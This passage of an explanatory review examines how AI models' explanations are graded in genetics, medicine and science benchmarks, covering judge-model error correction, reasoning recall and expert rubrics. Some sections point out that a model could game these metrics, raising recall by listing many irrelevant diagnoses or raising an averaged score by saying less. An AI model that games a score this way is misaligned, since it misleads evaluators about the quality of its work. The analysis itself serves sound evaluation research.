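However, partial credit can make models look more reliable than they are. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts marked models' proofs of university-level mathematics from 0 to 1. Models often averaged around 0.88 in analysis, the theory behind calculus, but the share of their proofs that reached the pass mark of 0.9 was lower. A high average can come from many almost correct proofs, which a mathematician cannot rely on.

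If the score is meant to show whether an explanation supports its label, a minor slip should count for much less than a broken inference. A grader can often tell them apart by correcting the error and checking whether the argument still works. Suppose a model writes that the altered PAH enzyme had 25% of normal activity, when the paper's figure is 20%. Both figures are below the panel's 50% threshold, so the argument for PS3_Supporting still works. If the model had cited the patient's blood instead, correcting the error would leave no laboratory result to support the code.

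Some cases are hard to place even with this test. The second broken argument in the physics study was about how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of the values had to be exactly equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, so both lie below 14 and the count was right. Yeadon and colleagues classed this as a failure of the argument, but someone who simply corrected the two numbers might call it a harmless slip.

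An error in an explanation can also matter even when it doesn't affect the label. If a curator copied the incorrect 25% figure into a public database, other geneticists would be working from a false measurement. Similarly, GPT-5's invented references did not make its orthopaedic answers wrong, but they would mislead a student who relied on them. Graders would do better to record such errors separately than to ignore them or fail the whole explanation because of them.

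### Sound reasoning with a wrong label

Models also sometimes give a wrong label after a sound explanation because of a purely mechanical slip. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark in which models predict the results of experiments, has a flag for responses that reason to one option and then give the letter of another. GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake in GeneBench over the sign of a variant's effect.

In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's final choice can differ from its reasoning. They turned 300 arithmetic problems and 300 deduction problems into multiple-choice questions, and in one version the right option was always "Something else". They tested models from 2024 or earlier.

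| Model | Problems | Reasoning correct | Option correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Arithmetic | 80.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | Arithmetic | 92.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | Deduction | 41.8% | 83.7% |

GPT-3.5 usually worked out the right number but then failed to choose the correct option, "Something else". Song and colleagues describe models that kept recalculating to reach one of the listed numbers. In deduction, GPT-4o instead chose the correct option despite bad reasoning, presumably because a wrong result that was not among the options also led it to "Something else".

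Partly sound reasoning is much more common. In *PhysElite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) scored 18 models on olympiad physics, grading the final answer and each step, with half credit for a partly correct step. Every model scored higher on the steps. Claude Opus 4.6 got 28.1% of the answers right but earned 49.6% of the credit for steps. These scores don't show that the wrong answers had sound derivations, since one bad step among ten good ones is enough to make the result wrong.

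Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, argue that when a model draws a wrong conclusion from correct premises, those premises are incomplete, because the right conclusion would follow from a complete set. Their argument allows for slips in the last step, and it assumes that the answer key is right.

Benchmarks and their grading programs often contain errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists traced 148 of 152 failures to the benchmark or its grading program, and the other four to the model. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Yeadon's team judged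 16 of the 99 reference answers they examined in Humanity's Last Exam to be incorrect or physically defective.

Medical answer keys can list a correct answer but leave out other reasonable ones. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* reports that most of the Gemini 3 Pro answers marked wrong were clinically reasonable alternatives to the expected answer.

A model may have a good reason to choose a code that is marked wrong. An evaluator can find such cases only by reading the explanations behind the answers marked wrong, and CGBench's match rates leave those answers out.

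## How close do models come to explanations that experts wrote?

CGBench's match rates cover only answers with the right code, so they measure how often a model that picks the curator's code also gives the curator's reason. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) similarly measures how many of a doctor's reasons for a diagnosis also appear in a model's reasoning. In the best results, GPT-4o matched the curators' explanations 70% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 64% of the doctors' reasons. Both figures are hard to interpret because the judge model's mistakes distort the first, and the second ignores wrong or irrelevant reasons.

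### Matching a curator's explanation

Queen and colleagues tried three prompts for the judge model. All three defined a match and included an instruction to answer "no" if two explanations contradict each other, describe different experiments, or draw different conclusions from the same experiment. The basic prompt contained only these instructions and the two explanations. The second prompt added a description of the task, the variant, the disease, the mode of inheritance, and the evidence code with its definition. The third also included the paper.

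To choose between the prompts, the team, helped by a medical trainee with experience in clinical genetics, reviewed 40 explanations by GPT-4o and Llama 4. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for how well it corresponded to the curator's, and counted 1 or 2 as a mismatch and 4 or 5 as a match. They left out pairs that scored 3 or that they were unsure about. The table compares the judge's verdicts with theirs. F1 combines two measures into one score: the share of real matches the judge accepted, and the share of its accepted pairs that really matched.

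| Judge's prompt | True positive rate | True negative rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.000 | 0.375 | 0.615 |
| With the task | 1.000 | 0.450 | 0.744 |
| With the task and the paper | 0.850 | 0.375 | 0.723 |

The judge did slightly worse when it had access to the paper. Queen and colleagues suggest that it may have started checking whether the explanations were correct instead of only whether they agreed, or that the long text may have distracted it. They chose the second prompt. Each majority vote combined 20 verdicts that covered both orders of the two explanations, because the order can affect a language model's verdict.

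They then compared explanations the models wrote with and without examples to learn from. Each of the 30 examples included a variant, a disease, a mode of inheritance, the curator's code and the curator's explanation, but not the paper.

| Model | Match rate, no examples | Match rate, 30 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.486 | 0.704 |
| o4-mini | 0.657 | 0.683 |
| Llama 4 | 0.534 | 0.564 |

Only GPT-4o clearly improved, as the gains for the other two models are smaller than the margins of error. Queen and colleagues suspect that the examples taught the models to write in the curators' style, which would make the judge more likely to rate their explanations as matching. This is plausible because curators write short notes about one or two results, and a model given 30 such notes will probably write something similar.

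Style can't fully explain the higher match rate, though. With 30 examples, GPT-4o's precision on the exact type of evidence also rose, from 0.383 to 0.469, and a program grades those codes without using the prose. So the model seems to have also learned something about how curators apply the codes. That improvement makes GPT-4o's match rates of 0.486 and 0.704 harder to compare, because the judge only graded explanations for correct codes, and the two rates therefore cover different sets of answers. A test of style alone could rewrite the explanations from the run without examples as curators' notes, keep their content the same, and run the judge again.

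### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

With the chosen prompt, the judge accepted every real match but rejected only 45% of the mismatches. Such a judge inflates models' scores, but simple algebra can correct them if its error rates are known.

Let *t* be the true match rate. The judge says "match" in two situations: when a pair really matches and the judge recognises it, and when a pair doesn't match and the judge misses the difference. The observed match rate is therefore

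observed = TPR × t + (1 − TNR) × (1 − t)

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives

observed = t × (TPR + TNR − 1) + (1 − TNR)

and solving for *t* gives

t = (observed + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The name comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the formula in the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. In the invented example of 100 pairs from earlier, the judge reported 86 matches, with a true positive rate of 0.95 and a true negative rate of 0.50. The formula gives (0.86 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.80, which is the expert's figure.

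For GPT-4o with 30 examples, the result is

(0.704 + 0.450 − 1) / (1.000 + 0.450 − 1) = 0.154 / 0.450 ≈ 0.34

so the model would have matched the curators about a third of the time, or half as often as the judge reported. By the same calculation, o4-mini's 0.683 becomes 0.30 and Llama 4's 0.564 becomes 0.03. GPT-4o's 0.486 without examples becomes −0.14, which is impossible.

The number is negative because the judge's match rates were lower than they could be if it caught only 45% of mismatches. Such a judge accepts the other 55%, so its match rate should be at least 0.55 even if no explanation matches. The actual rates were 0.486 for GPT-4o and 0.534 for Llama 4 when the models had no examples. The judge must have caught more than half of the mismatches in GPT-4o's explanations, so the 45% doesn't apply to the full set of explanations.

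Part of the problem is that people checked so few pairs. The published rates and F1 for the chosen prompt are consistent with the judge accepting all 16 matches and catching 9 of 20 mismatches. (The same arithmetic gives a different mix of matches and mismatches for each of the other two prompts, so the three sets of figures can't all describe the same pairs.) If the judge caught 9 of 20, its true negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.66. Over that range, the corrected rate for GPT-4o with 30 examples runs from zero to 0.55. At the upper end, the impossible figure for GPT-4o without examples becomes a believable 0.22.

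The reviewed pairs also seem to differ from the rest. On the same reading of the figures, the judge accepted 27 of the 36 (75%), a higher match rate than it gave any model in the full results. The reviewers found that 16 matched.

Lee and colleagues replace impossible values with 0 or 1. That would give GPT-4o a match rate of zero when prompted without examples, which is possible but hardly believable. Their more useful advice is to report a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, and to have people check enough examples to make the interval narrow. In one of their cases, where the judge had a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.7, an interval less than 0.1 wide required people to check about 200 examples. CGBench's judge had a lower true negative rate, and the team reviewed 40 examples.

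*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that the correction is unstable when the judge is weak. The formula divides by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts mismatches as readily as matches. In CGBench it is 0.45, so the correction more than doubles any error in the observed rate and any observed gap between two models, whether or not the gap is real.

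Fiedler also warns against checking a judge on one model's answers and using the result to correct another's. In one test, Mistral Large judged two smaller models' answers to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Its TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for Gemma 3. When Fiedler used a shared correction for both models, one comparison showed a difference in the wrong direction with high confidence. In simulations where the judge's performance differed enough between models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. This matters for CGBench because its team reviewed explanations from GPT-4o and Llama 4 but also used the judge on o4-mini.

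Neither the raw nor the corrected match rates can therefore be taken at face value. If the judge accepts every true match, the raw rates are upper limits, and GPT-4o's explanation failed to match the curator's in at least three of every ten answers with the right code. But the evidence for this comes from a similarly small number of pairs, and Queen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge needs much more validation.

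### What a mismatch shows

According to the CGBench abstract, models "often hallucinate or misinterpret results even when correctly classifying evidence". The match rates can't establish this, even with a perfect judge, because the method also counts a valid alternative reading as a failure to match the curator.

A model may also fail because it wasn't given the evidence the curator used. Queen and colleagues gave the models the text of each paper without its figures, tables or supplementary files, and they cite estimates that much of the evidence about variants is in the supplements. Suppose a paper reports an enzyme's activity only in a supplementary table, and its main text describes a different experiment on the same variant. The curator would cite the activity, while a model that interpreted the text correctly would cite the other experiment. Even if both chose the same code, the judge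 should call the pair a mismatch because the evidence is different.

To find out how many mismatches are real errors, someone would have to compare each mismatched explanation with the paper and classify it as an invention, a misreading, a valid alternative or a case where the model lacked the evidence. Only inventions and misreadings would support the claim in the abstract.

### A second comparison with curators' notes

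No one seems to have published match rates for newer models on CGBench, so its results describe models from 2024 and early 2025. The closest follow-up is *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (Saadat and Fellay, 2026), which paired 466 variants from ClinGen records with the papers that the curators had cited. The records used PS3 or BS3, the two codes for laboratory tests. Two models, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, had to find the right variant in each paper, decide whether the evidence supported PS3 or BS3, and write a summary of two to five sentences.

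A judge model, GPT-4.1, scored how well each summary matched the relevant part of the curator's text, from 1 (a poor match) to 5 (a nearly complete one). It was instructed to check for factual consistency and coverage of the main results, and to penalise unsupported claims. Unlike CGBench's yes-or-no verdict, this scale can distinguish a partial match from a complete one.

The two models received similar scores for their summaries, but their labels were very different. When the curator had recorded a normal laboratory result (BS3), GPT-4o mini labeled it as evidence of disease (PS3) in 63% of the cases it decided, compared with 17% for o4-mini.

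The explanation scores probably missed this because BS3 was rare. Based on the published figures, there was at most about one BS3 case for every eight PS3 cases, so even a serious weakness on BS3 would barely change the overall distribution. Breaking down the explanation scores by code might have revealed it. As published, though, the labels were more informative than the explanations about an error that matters to patients.

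Neither the labels nor the explanation scores helped much with the strength of the evidence. Both models chose the right level of strength only about a third of the time. Strength depends on how well a test has been validated, and Saadat and Fellay suggest that papers often leave this information implicit or put it in figures and supplements. A summary can report the main result correctly and still give a curator no basis for choosing between PS3 and PS3_Supporting.

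### Counting a doctor's reasons

Matching treats each explanation as a whole. Wu and colleagues instead divided experts' explanations from case reports into separate reasons and counted how many the model also gave. Case reports are articles in which doctors describe an unusual patient, and many explain why the doctors chose one diagnosis and ruled out others.

The team started with 98,994 open-access case reports and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential", as in "differential diagnosis", the list of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms. The language model o4-mini turned each report into a description of the patient, a numbered list of the doctors' reasons, and a final diagnosis. Models then filtered out unsuitable or unfaithful cases, leaving 14,489, including 13,092 for training and 897 for testing.

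The reference explanations are therefore reasons that doctors gave and a language model extracted. To check the extraction, four physicians reviewed 100 of the cases. They judged the reasons clinically relevant and faithful to the original report in 93% of those cases, and found no invented details in 98%.

Wu and colleagues call their measure reasoning recall. For case *i*, let Rᵢ be the set of reasons in the case report and Tᵢ the set of reasons in the model's reasoning trace. The recall for that case is

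cᵢ = |Rᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / |Rᵢ|

which is the number of the doctors' reasons that the model mentioned, divided by the number they gave. Reasoning recall is the average of cᵢ over all the cases, so a case with two reasons counts as much as one with ten.

One of their examples concerns a patient with Wilson disease, an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body. The patient had received a liver transplant and later developed psychosis. The doctors diagnosed schizophrenia after ruling out three other explanations:

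- The Wilson disease had returned. Tests found no abnormal build-up of copper.
- Tacrolimus, a drug that prevents the body from rejecting a transplant, had caused the psychosis. Its level in the blood had not risen before the psychosis began, and the psychosis continued after the level fell.
- Drug use or another illness was responsible. The doctors found no evidence of either.

The explanation from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, included the normal copper results but not the other two reasons, so its recall was one out of three. The model's diagnosis, "post-liver-transplant psychosis", was wrong. After training on other cases from the dataset, the same model produced an explanation with all three reasons and a diagnosis of schizophrenia.

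A judge model, again o4-mini, decided whether each of the doctors' reasons appeared in the trace. A physician checked 89 of these decisions and agreed with 84 (94%). Agreement was far higher than for CGBench's judge, perhaps because looking for one specific reason in a text is easier than deciding whether two explanations reach the same conclusion. But the correction formula requires separate rates for reasons wrongly credited and reasons overlooked, and the agreement figure doesn't show how many of the judge's five errors were of each kind.

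DeepSeek-R1 had the highest recall of the models the team scored, at 64.2%. Its accuracy was 48% when a case counted as solved if any of ten attempts gave the right diagnosis, but 32% on a single attempt. The 64.2% also describes R1's reasoning on its better attempts, because the team scored the trace from a correct attempt whenever there was one.

### Why longer answers score higher

Reasoning recall measures what a model leaves out but not what it adds. Wu and colleagues had good grounds for this, because case reports don't list every valid reason for a diagnosis. A measure that penalised additions would lower a model's score for giving a sound reason that the doctors hadn't written down.

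However, a model can raise its recall by mentioning more. If a report rules out three diseases, a model that lists 20 possible diseases will probably cover all three, even if most of the others are irrelevant. Across the models in the study, recall correlated slightly more strongly with average trace length (0.79) than with accuracy (0.71). These correlations don't prove that padding raised any model's score, because the study included only a handful of models and a longer trace may contain more careful reasoning. But they make it unsafe to compare the recall of models that write at very different lengths.

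The Wilson disease example also shows that a model can give a bad reason without losing marks. The trained model first suggested that the patient's body might be rejecting the liver because the patient had stopped taking tacrolimus and another drug. It then ruled this out because the tacrolimus level was low. But a low level is expected in a patient who has stopped taking the drug, so it supports the possibility of rejection. The model still scored three out of three because the doctors' list did not mention rejection.

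A second measure, the share of the model's reasons that are sound, would detect this mistake. An expert or a very good judge model would have to assess each reason the model added on its merits, because the case report contains nothing to compare it with.

### Models with hidden reasoning

OpenAI's o3 had the best diagnoses in the study, solving 64.5% of the cases within ten attempts, but it has no recall score because OpenAI does not give users its full reasoning trace. Wu and colleagues decided against asking o3 to write out its reasoning, since the text might differ from the reasoning that actually led to the diagnosis.

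Scoring the reasoning trace makes sense if the aim is to study how a model reasons, but to grade explanations it is better to score the text that the model writes on request, because that is what a doctor would read. A trace is a poor substitute because it can include ideas that the model considered and dropped, and these can earn credit for recall even if the model would leave them out of an explanation. R1's 64.2% is therefore a score for its trace, and its explanations to a doctor might score higher or lower.

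### Training on doctors' reasons

Wu and colleagues also used their dataset to train three small open models. They first had each model rewrite the numbered lists of reasons as continuous prose, without adding information, and then trained it on the result. Each model did its own rewriting so that it could not pick up knowledge from a stronger one. The table gives the results on the test cases, with accuracy measured over ten attempts.

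| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedReason-8B | 40.7% | 52.2% | 38.2% | 50.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% | 48.5% | 33.2% | 47.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.4% | 48.6% | 28.7% | 42.5% |

With training, the models' recall rose by an average of 29% and their accuracy by an average of 41%, relative to their starting scores. The paper's abstract swaps these two figures. After training, MedReason-8B was more accurate than R1, a far larger model, but its recall was still 12 points lower.

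The models also improved on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that were not in the training data. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 21.2% to 30.8%. So they had learned more than the format of the dataset. But we can't tell how much of the gain came from the doctors' reasons, because the experiment compares the trained models with models that had no training on the 13,092 cases. A model trained on the same cases with only the final diagnoses might also have improved.

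The results for Llama-3.1-8B give some cause for doubt. Its diagnostic accuracy rose by 44% in relative terms, but its recall of the doctors' reasons rose by only 8%. Before this study, the developers of MedReason-8B had built it by training Llama-3.1-8B on medical reasoning generated by another model. It was more accurate than the original Llama, but its recall was lower.

### Newer results on the same cases

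Two studies from 2026 tested newer systems on MedCaseReasoning, and in both, higher recall did not always go with higher accuracy. In *MultiDx*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) built several systems on DeepSeek-R1 and tested them on 300 of the cases. One was an agent that searched the web before giving a diagnosis. Their own system, MultiDx, combined web search with similar cases from the training set, including the doctors' reasons for each diagnosis, and then compared the candidate diagnoses.

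In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on rules from clinical guidelines. They converted each recommendation into a short program, ran it on invented patients, and trained the model to reach the program's answer and explain the steps. They compared the resulting model, MedGuideX-9B, with GPT-5.0 on all 897 test cases.

| System | Study | Reasoning recall | Accuracy |
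|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Deng and colleagues | 64.8% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Deng and colleagues | 63.8% | 28.4% |
| Web-search agent using R1 | Deng and colleagues | 55.7% | 41.6% |
| MultiDx using R1 | Deng and colleagues | 66.2% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.0 | Shen and colleagues | 50.8% | 55.0% |
| MedGuideX-9B | Shen and colleagues | 62.8% | 41.4% |

Accuracy here means the system's first choice of diagnosis was right. The two studies used different cases and judged them differently, so comparisons are safest within each study.

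Web search made R1 more accurate but reduced its recall of the doctors' reasons by nine points. With search, R1 may have found the answer by a route that the doctors did not take, or its final text may have left out diseases it had already ruled out. Qwen3-14B mentioned almost as many of the doctors' reasons as R1 but was right less often. MultiDx had the best recall in the study, but it beat plain R1 by only 1.4 points even though it had access to ten similar cases with the doctors' reasoning. Examples of expert writing helped much less here than they did for GPT-4o in CGBench, possibly because a judge that looks for specific reasons is less sensitive to style than one that compares two whole texts.

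Deng and colleagues also tested the systems on 50 clinical notes from DiReCT, another dataset in which physicians wrote out the reasoning behind each diagnosis. Having R1 revise its own answers raised its recall on these notes from 47.3% to 66.2%, but raised its accuracy only from 29.3% to 30.0%. On MedCaseReasoning, the same method had lowered both. A change in recall is therefore a poor guide to whether a system's diagnoses have improved.

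GPT-5.0 was the most accurate system in the table but had the lowest recall. Shen and colleagues scored the reasoning that GPT-5.0 wrote on request, the kind of text that Wu's team had declined to score for o3. The result could mean that GPT-5.0 reasons differently from the doctors, or that it considered their reasons but did not write them down. Length may also matter, because the study limited each response to 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) by default, and recall favours a model that uses its space to list alternatives.

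The team also asked two physicians to compare the two models' explanations on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, without telling them which model had written which. Both physicians assessed ten of the cases, which made 40 comparisons in all. They judged MedGuideX's reasoning more complete in 36 comparisons and GPT-5.0's in three. They preferred MedGuideX on the validity of its reasoning by 23 to 6, with 11 ties, and split almost evenly on which was more concise, 17 to 16. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of cases favoured MedGuideX, so these results are weaker evidence that higher recall goes with better explanations than results from a random sample would have been.

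## Can expert knowledge be turned into a marking scheme?

An evaluator can ask experts to list in advance the points a good explanation should contain. A grader then looks for those points in the model's explanation, whatever its wording, instead of comparing it with one expert's text. The experts can write one list of criteria for a whole field, as in T-FIX, or a separate rubric for every task, as in LifeSciBench. A list for a whole field takes much less work, but it can't include points specific to a particular patient or experiment.

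### One list for a whole field

T-FIX has seven tasks with 100 examples each. In cosmology, models estimate two properties of the universe from a map of its matter, and classify stars and other objects by how their brightness changes. In psychology, they rate the politeness of messages between Wikipedia editors and name the emotion in Reddit comments. In medicine, they predict sepsis, predict cardiac arrest, and mark where a surgeon can safely cut when removing a gallbladder.

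Havaldar and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 search the literature and draft a list of criteria with citations. A specialist then deleted wrong or irrelevant criteria, added missing ones, and checked that others in the field would accept the result. The sepsis list has nine criteria, including an age of at least 65, systolic blood pressure below 90, and high blood lactate.

In the first version of the paper, GPT-4o graded each explanation in three steps. It split the explanation into single claims, then removed any claim that the patient's data did not support or that did not help to explain the prediction. This filter removed about 28% of claims. Finally, it matched each remaining claim to the closest criterion and labelled the fit "complete", "partial" or "none", worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Removed claims also scored 0, and the explanation's score was the average over all its claims.

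Under these rules, the earlier explanation for a high risk of sepsis would score roughly as follows:

| Claim | Closest criterion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is 37 | Age of at least 65 | 0.5 |
| Glucose is high | None | 0 |
| Blood pressure is low | Low blood pressure linked to sepsis | 1 |
| The patient seems distressed | None (the filter would probably remove it, as the data are measurements and drugs) | 0 |

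The average is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375. A stricter grader might give the blood pressure only half a point because the claim includes no number, which would lower the score to 0.25.

The half point for age comes from the paper itself and is generous. The model was right to consider age, but it treated being 37 as evidence that the patient was at risk of sepsis, when being 37 lowers that risk. Havaldar and colleagues would give a full point for saying that a patient is not at risk because they are 37.

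The table shows the results for four models from 2024, each asked for an answer and a short explanation. The last column gives the kappa between human annotators who checked the grading.

| Task | Criteria | Alignment scores | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps of matter | 6 | 0.33–0.62 | 0.41 |
| Stars and other objects | 7 | 0.57–0.73 | 0.49 |
| Politeness | 19 | 0.55–0.56 | 0.66 |
| Emotion | 18 | 0.49–0.53 | 0.62 |
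| Gallbladder surgery | 11 | 0.21–0.37 | 0.44 |
| Cardiac arrest | 10 | 0.43–0.46 | 0.48 |
| Sepsis | 9 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.35 |

Prompts that told the models to reason step by step, question themselves or divide the problem into parts did not reliably raise the scores.

### Why a short, safe explanation wins

Because the score is an average over the claims the model chose to make, a model can raise it by saying less. If an explanation has *n* claims with an average score of *S*, adding a claim that scores *s* changes the average by

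(s − S) / (n + 1)

Adding a claim raises an explanation's average score only if the claim scores above the current average. If the explanation already has a perfect score, any added claim that is not a complete match lowers it.

This comparison uses three explanations of the same sepsis prediction. The short one contains only the claim that blood pressure is low. The original has four claims. The thorough one is an invented example that correctly cites five of the nine criteria and includes two sound observations that are not among them.

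| Explanation | Average over the model's claims | Share of the nine criteria covered |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Original | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Thorough | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The T-FIX score ranks the short explanation highest, even though a doctor would learn the most from the thorough one. Like precision, the score divides by the number of claims the model made, so irrelevant claims lower it but omissions don't. Reasoning recall has the opposite fault, because a model can raise it by mentioning everything.

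This could not have distorted the published comparison much, because every prompt asked for an explanation of three to five sentences. It would matter if a developer trained a model to maximise the score, or compared models without setting a length for their explanations.

Adding a measure of coverage is difficult. Havaldar and colleagues point out that a good explanation usually refers to only three to five criteria, so scoring it against the full list would be unfair. For example, a model shouldn't be expected to cite high lactate when a patient's lactate is normal. They instead measured how evenly GPT-4o's claims were spread over the criteria across a whole dataset. This can reveal that a model always cites the same two signs, but it can't identify a bad omission in a single explanation. To identify those omissions, somebody has to decide which criteria apply to each patient.

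### What splitting loses

Some reasons count only in combination. One of the sepsis criteria requires a patient to have at least two of four signs of inflammation. The sepsis specialist who reviewed the grading noticed that the model treated a high temperature and fast breathing as separate claims. Together they meet the criterion, but neither does alone. An explanation can therefore lose marks when it is split into separate claims, even if the original sentence contained everything a doctor needed.

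Claims that something is absent are also hard to grade. One claim in the gallbladder task was that dense scar tissue hid the cystic plate, a landmark that surgeons expose to check that they are cutting in the right place. The grader gave it no credit because it describes the opposite of the criterion "cystic plate exposed". But the task is to explain both where cutting is safe and where it is unsafe, and the same list includes advice to change approach when scarring hides the anatomy. Giving no credit here is also hard to reconcile with giving the full point for saying that a 37-year-old is not at risk.

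### Expert-like explanations and wrong answers

Havaldar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between alignment scores and accuracy. On the astronomical objects, for example, GPT-4o had an alignment score of 0.73, the highest of any model on any task, but classified only 10% of the objects correctly. Guessing among the 14 classes would give about 7%. OpenAI's o1 was right more often (17%) but had a lower alignment score (0.57).

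GPT-4o evidently discussed the features astronomers use, such as how quickly an object brightens and fades, but didn't draw the right conclusion from them. One claim that received full marks was that a prominent peak followed by a gradual decline is characteristic of a type Ia supernova. That is true of type Ia supernovae in general, so a model could write it about almost any object with a peak. Graders can use a list for a whole field to check that an explanation is about the right things, but the list doesn't include the right answer for a given case.

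Havaldar and colleagues infer from the weak correlation that high-performing models do not rely on expert reasoning, but their data are too limited to support this. The alignment scores for politeness differ by only about 0.01 between models, so there is almost no variation to correlate with accuracy. In the cardiac task, the labels record abnormal vital signs rather than cardiac arrests. The team labelled a patient "yes" if at least three vital signs, such as heart rate and blood oxygen, went outside set limits within a two-minute window. Cardiologists' criteria for an impending arrest might predict these labels poorly even if they predict arrests well.

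### How firm are the criteria?

Doctoral students in machine learning checked the grading, working in pairs on five explanations per field. They agreed well on whether GPT-4o had split the text properly (kappa = 0.72) but less well on whether it had filtered the claims correctly (0.40) or scored them as an expert would (0.41). Their agreement was lowest for sepsis. Specialists also reviewed 10 to 20 claims each and mostly agreed with the scores, but the paper reports their views only in prose.

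The choice of grading model can also greatly affect the scores. When Havaldar and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the grader, Gemini rejected every claim about gallbladder surgery as irrelevant, and all four models being graded scored zero. The team still calls the method robust to the choice of grader, because the ranking of the models in cosmology hardly changed.

In the first version, a single specialist approved the criteria for each field, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. The revised version consulted ten experts in all, and some of the medical criteria changed:

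- The surgical list went from 11 criteria to nine. It had told surgeons to begin cutting at one particular point, and now allows several.
- The cardiac list had described short runs of abnormal heartbeats as a sign of high risk. It now calls them relatively benign and notes that they do not always signal an arrest.
- Widening of one part of the heart's electrical signal joined the cardiac list, and dangerous fast rhythms disappeared from it. An example in the revised paper still gives full marks under the deleted criterion.

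The same explanation could therefore score differently under the two lists. The revised version also changed the grading model and parts of the method but reports the same kappas, which presumably describe the old grader.

### A separate rubric for every task

For LifeSciBench, which OpenAI released in June 2026, Liu and colleagues took the more expensive approach of recruiting 173 scientists to write 750 tasks and a rubric for each. All the scientists had doctorates and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. The rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. Each criterion is supposed to cover a single point that a grader can mark as met or not met from the response alone. A model's score is the share of available points it earns, and it passes a task if it scores at least 70%.

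| Model | Average score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

On 109 of the tasks, GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model, passed less than 20% of the time but still earned at least half of the points. Under pass-or-fail grading like GeneBench's, it would get almost no credit for these tasks. According to Liu and colleagues, the model may have found relevant evidence but missed a constraint, left a calculation incomplete, or failed to turn its reasoning into a usable decision.

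The rubrics also let an evaluator assess separate skills within a response, which a single label does not allow. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind scored 44.8% on tasks that required handling uncertainty and caveats, compared with 29.3% for GPT-5.5.

These figures depend on the accuracy of the automated grading, and there is little published evidence about that. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which independent experts graded a sample of responses with the same rubrics. They say they report the correlation between the experts' scores and the automated ones, the average error, and the agreement on passes and failures, but none of these numbers appear in the paper or OpenAI's announcement. The paper also doesn't name the grading model. A separate group of 453 experts reviewed the tasks, and over 96% of their ratings were favourable on every question,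 including whether a task tested and graded the right reasoning. Those ratings support the design of the tasks and rubrics, but they don't show whether the automated grader applies the rubrics accurately.

The scores also cover only models from mid-2026 or earlier. OpenAI has since released a successor, described in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). OpenAI's product page, *Rosalind*, advertises a 4.42% gain in "performance per token" on LifeSciBench, but this measures efficiency and can't be converted into a score or a pass rate.

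### One rubric, line by line

The main sample task is the one about the cervical tumour. Before recommending one or two targeted therapies, the model has to sort the spots on a slice of the tumour into four clusters by gene activity and name the main cell type in each. It must base its recommendation on how strongly tumour and healthy tissue express each drug's target. Liu and colleagues show 18 lines of the rubric:

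| Part of the rubric | Lines | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Cell types in the clusters | 4 | 30 |
| Possible targets and their measurements | 9 | 21 |
| Recommendations | 5 | 25 |

Nearly all of these lines name a finding. A model earns 10 points for identifying two clusters as tumour, 3 for naming the protein HER2 as a possible target, and 2 for reporting that 90 to 100% of tumour spots express another protein, F3. A program could check most of them if the model filled in a form.

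Only two lines, together worth 9 of the 76 visible points, include a reason. One requires the model to connect the drug that is not yet a standard treatment to the tumour's expression of the protein NECTIN4. The other gives credit for saying that checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help immune cells attack a tumour, may not work well because the slice has no distinct cluster of immune cells.

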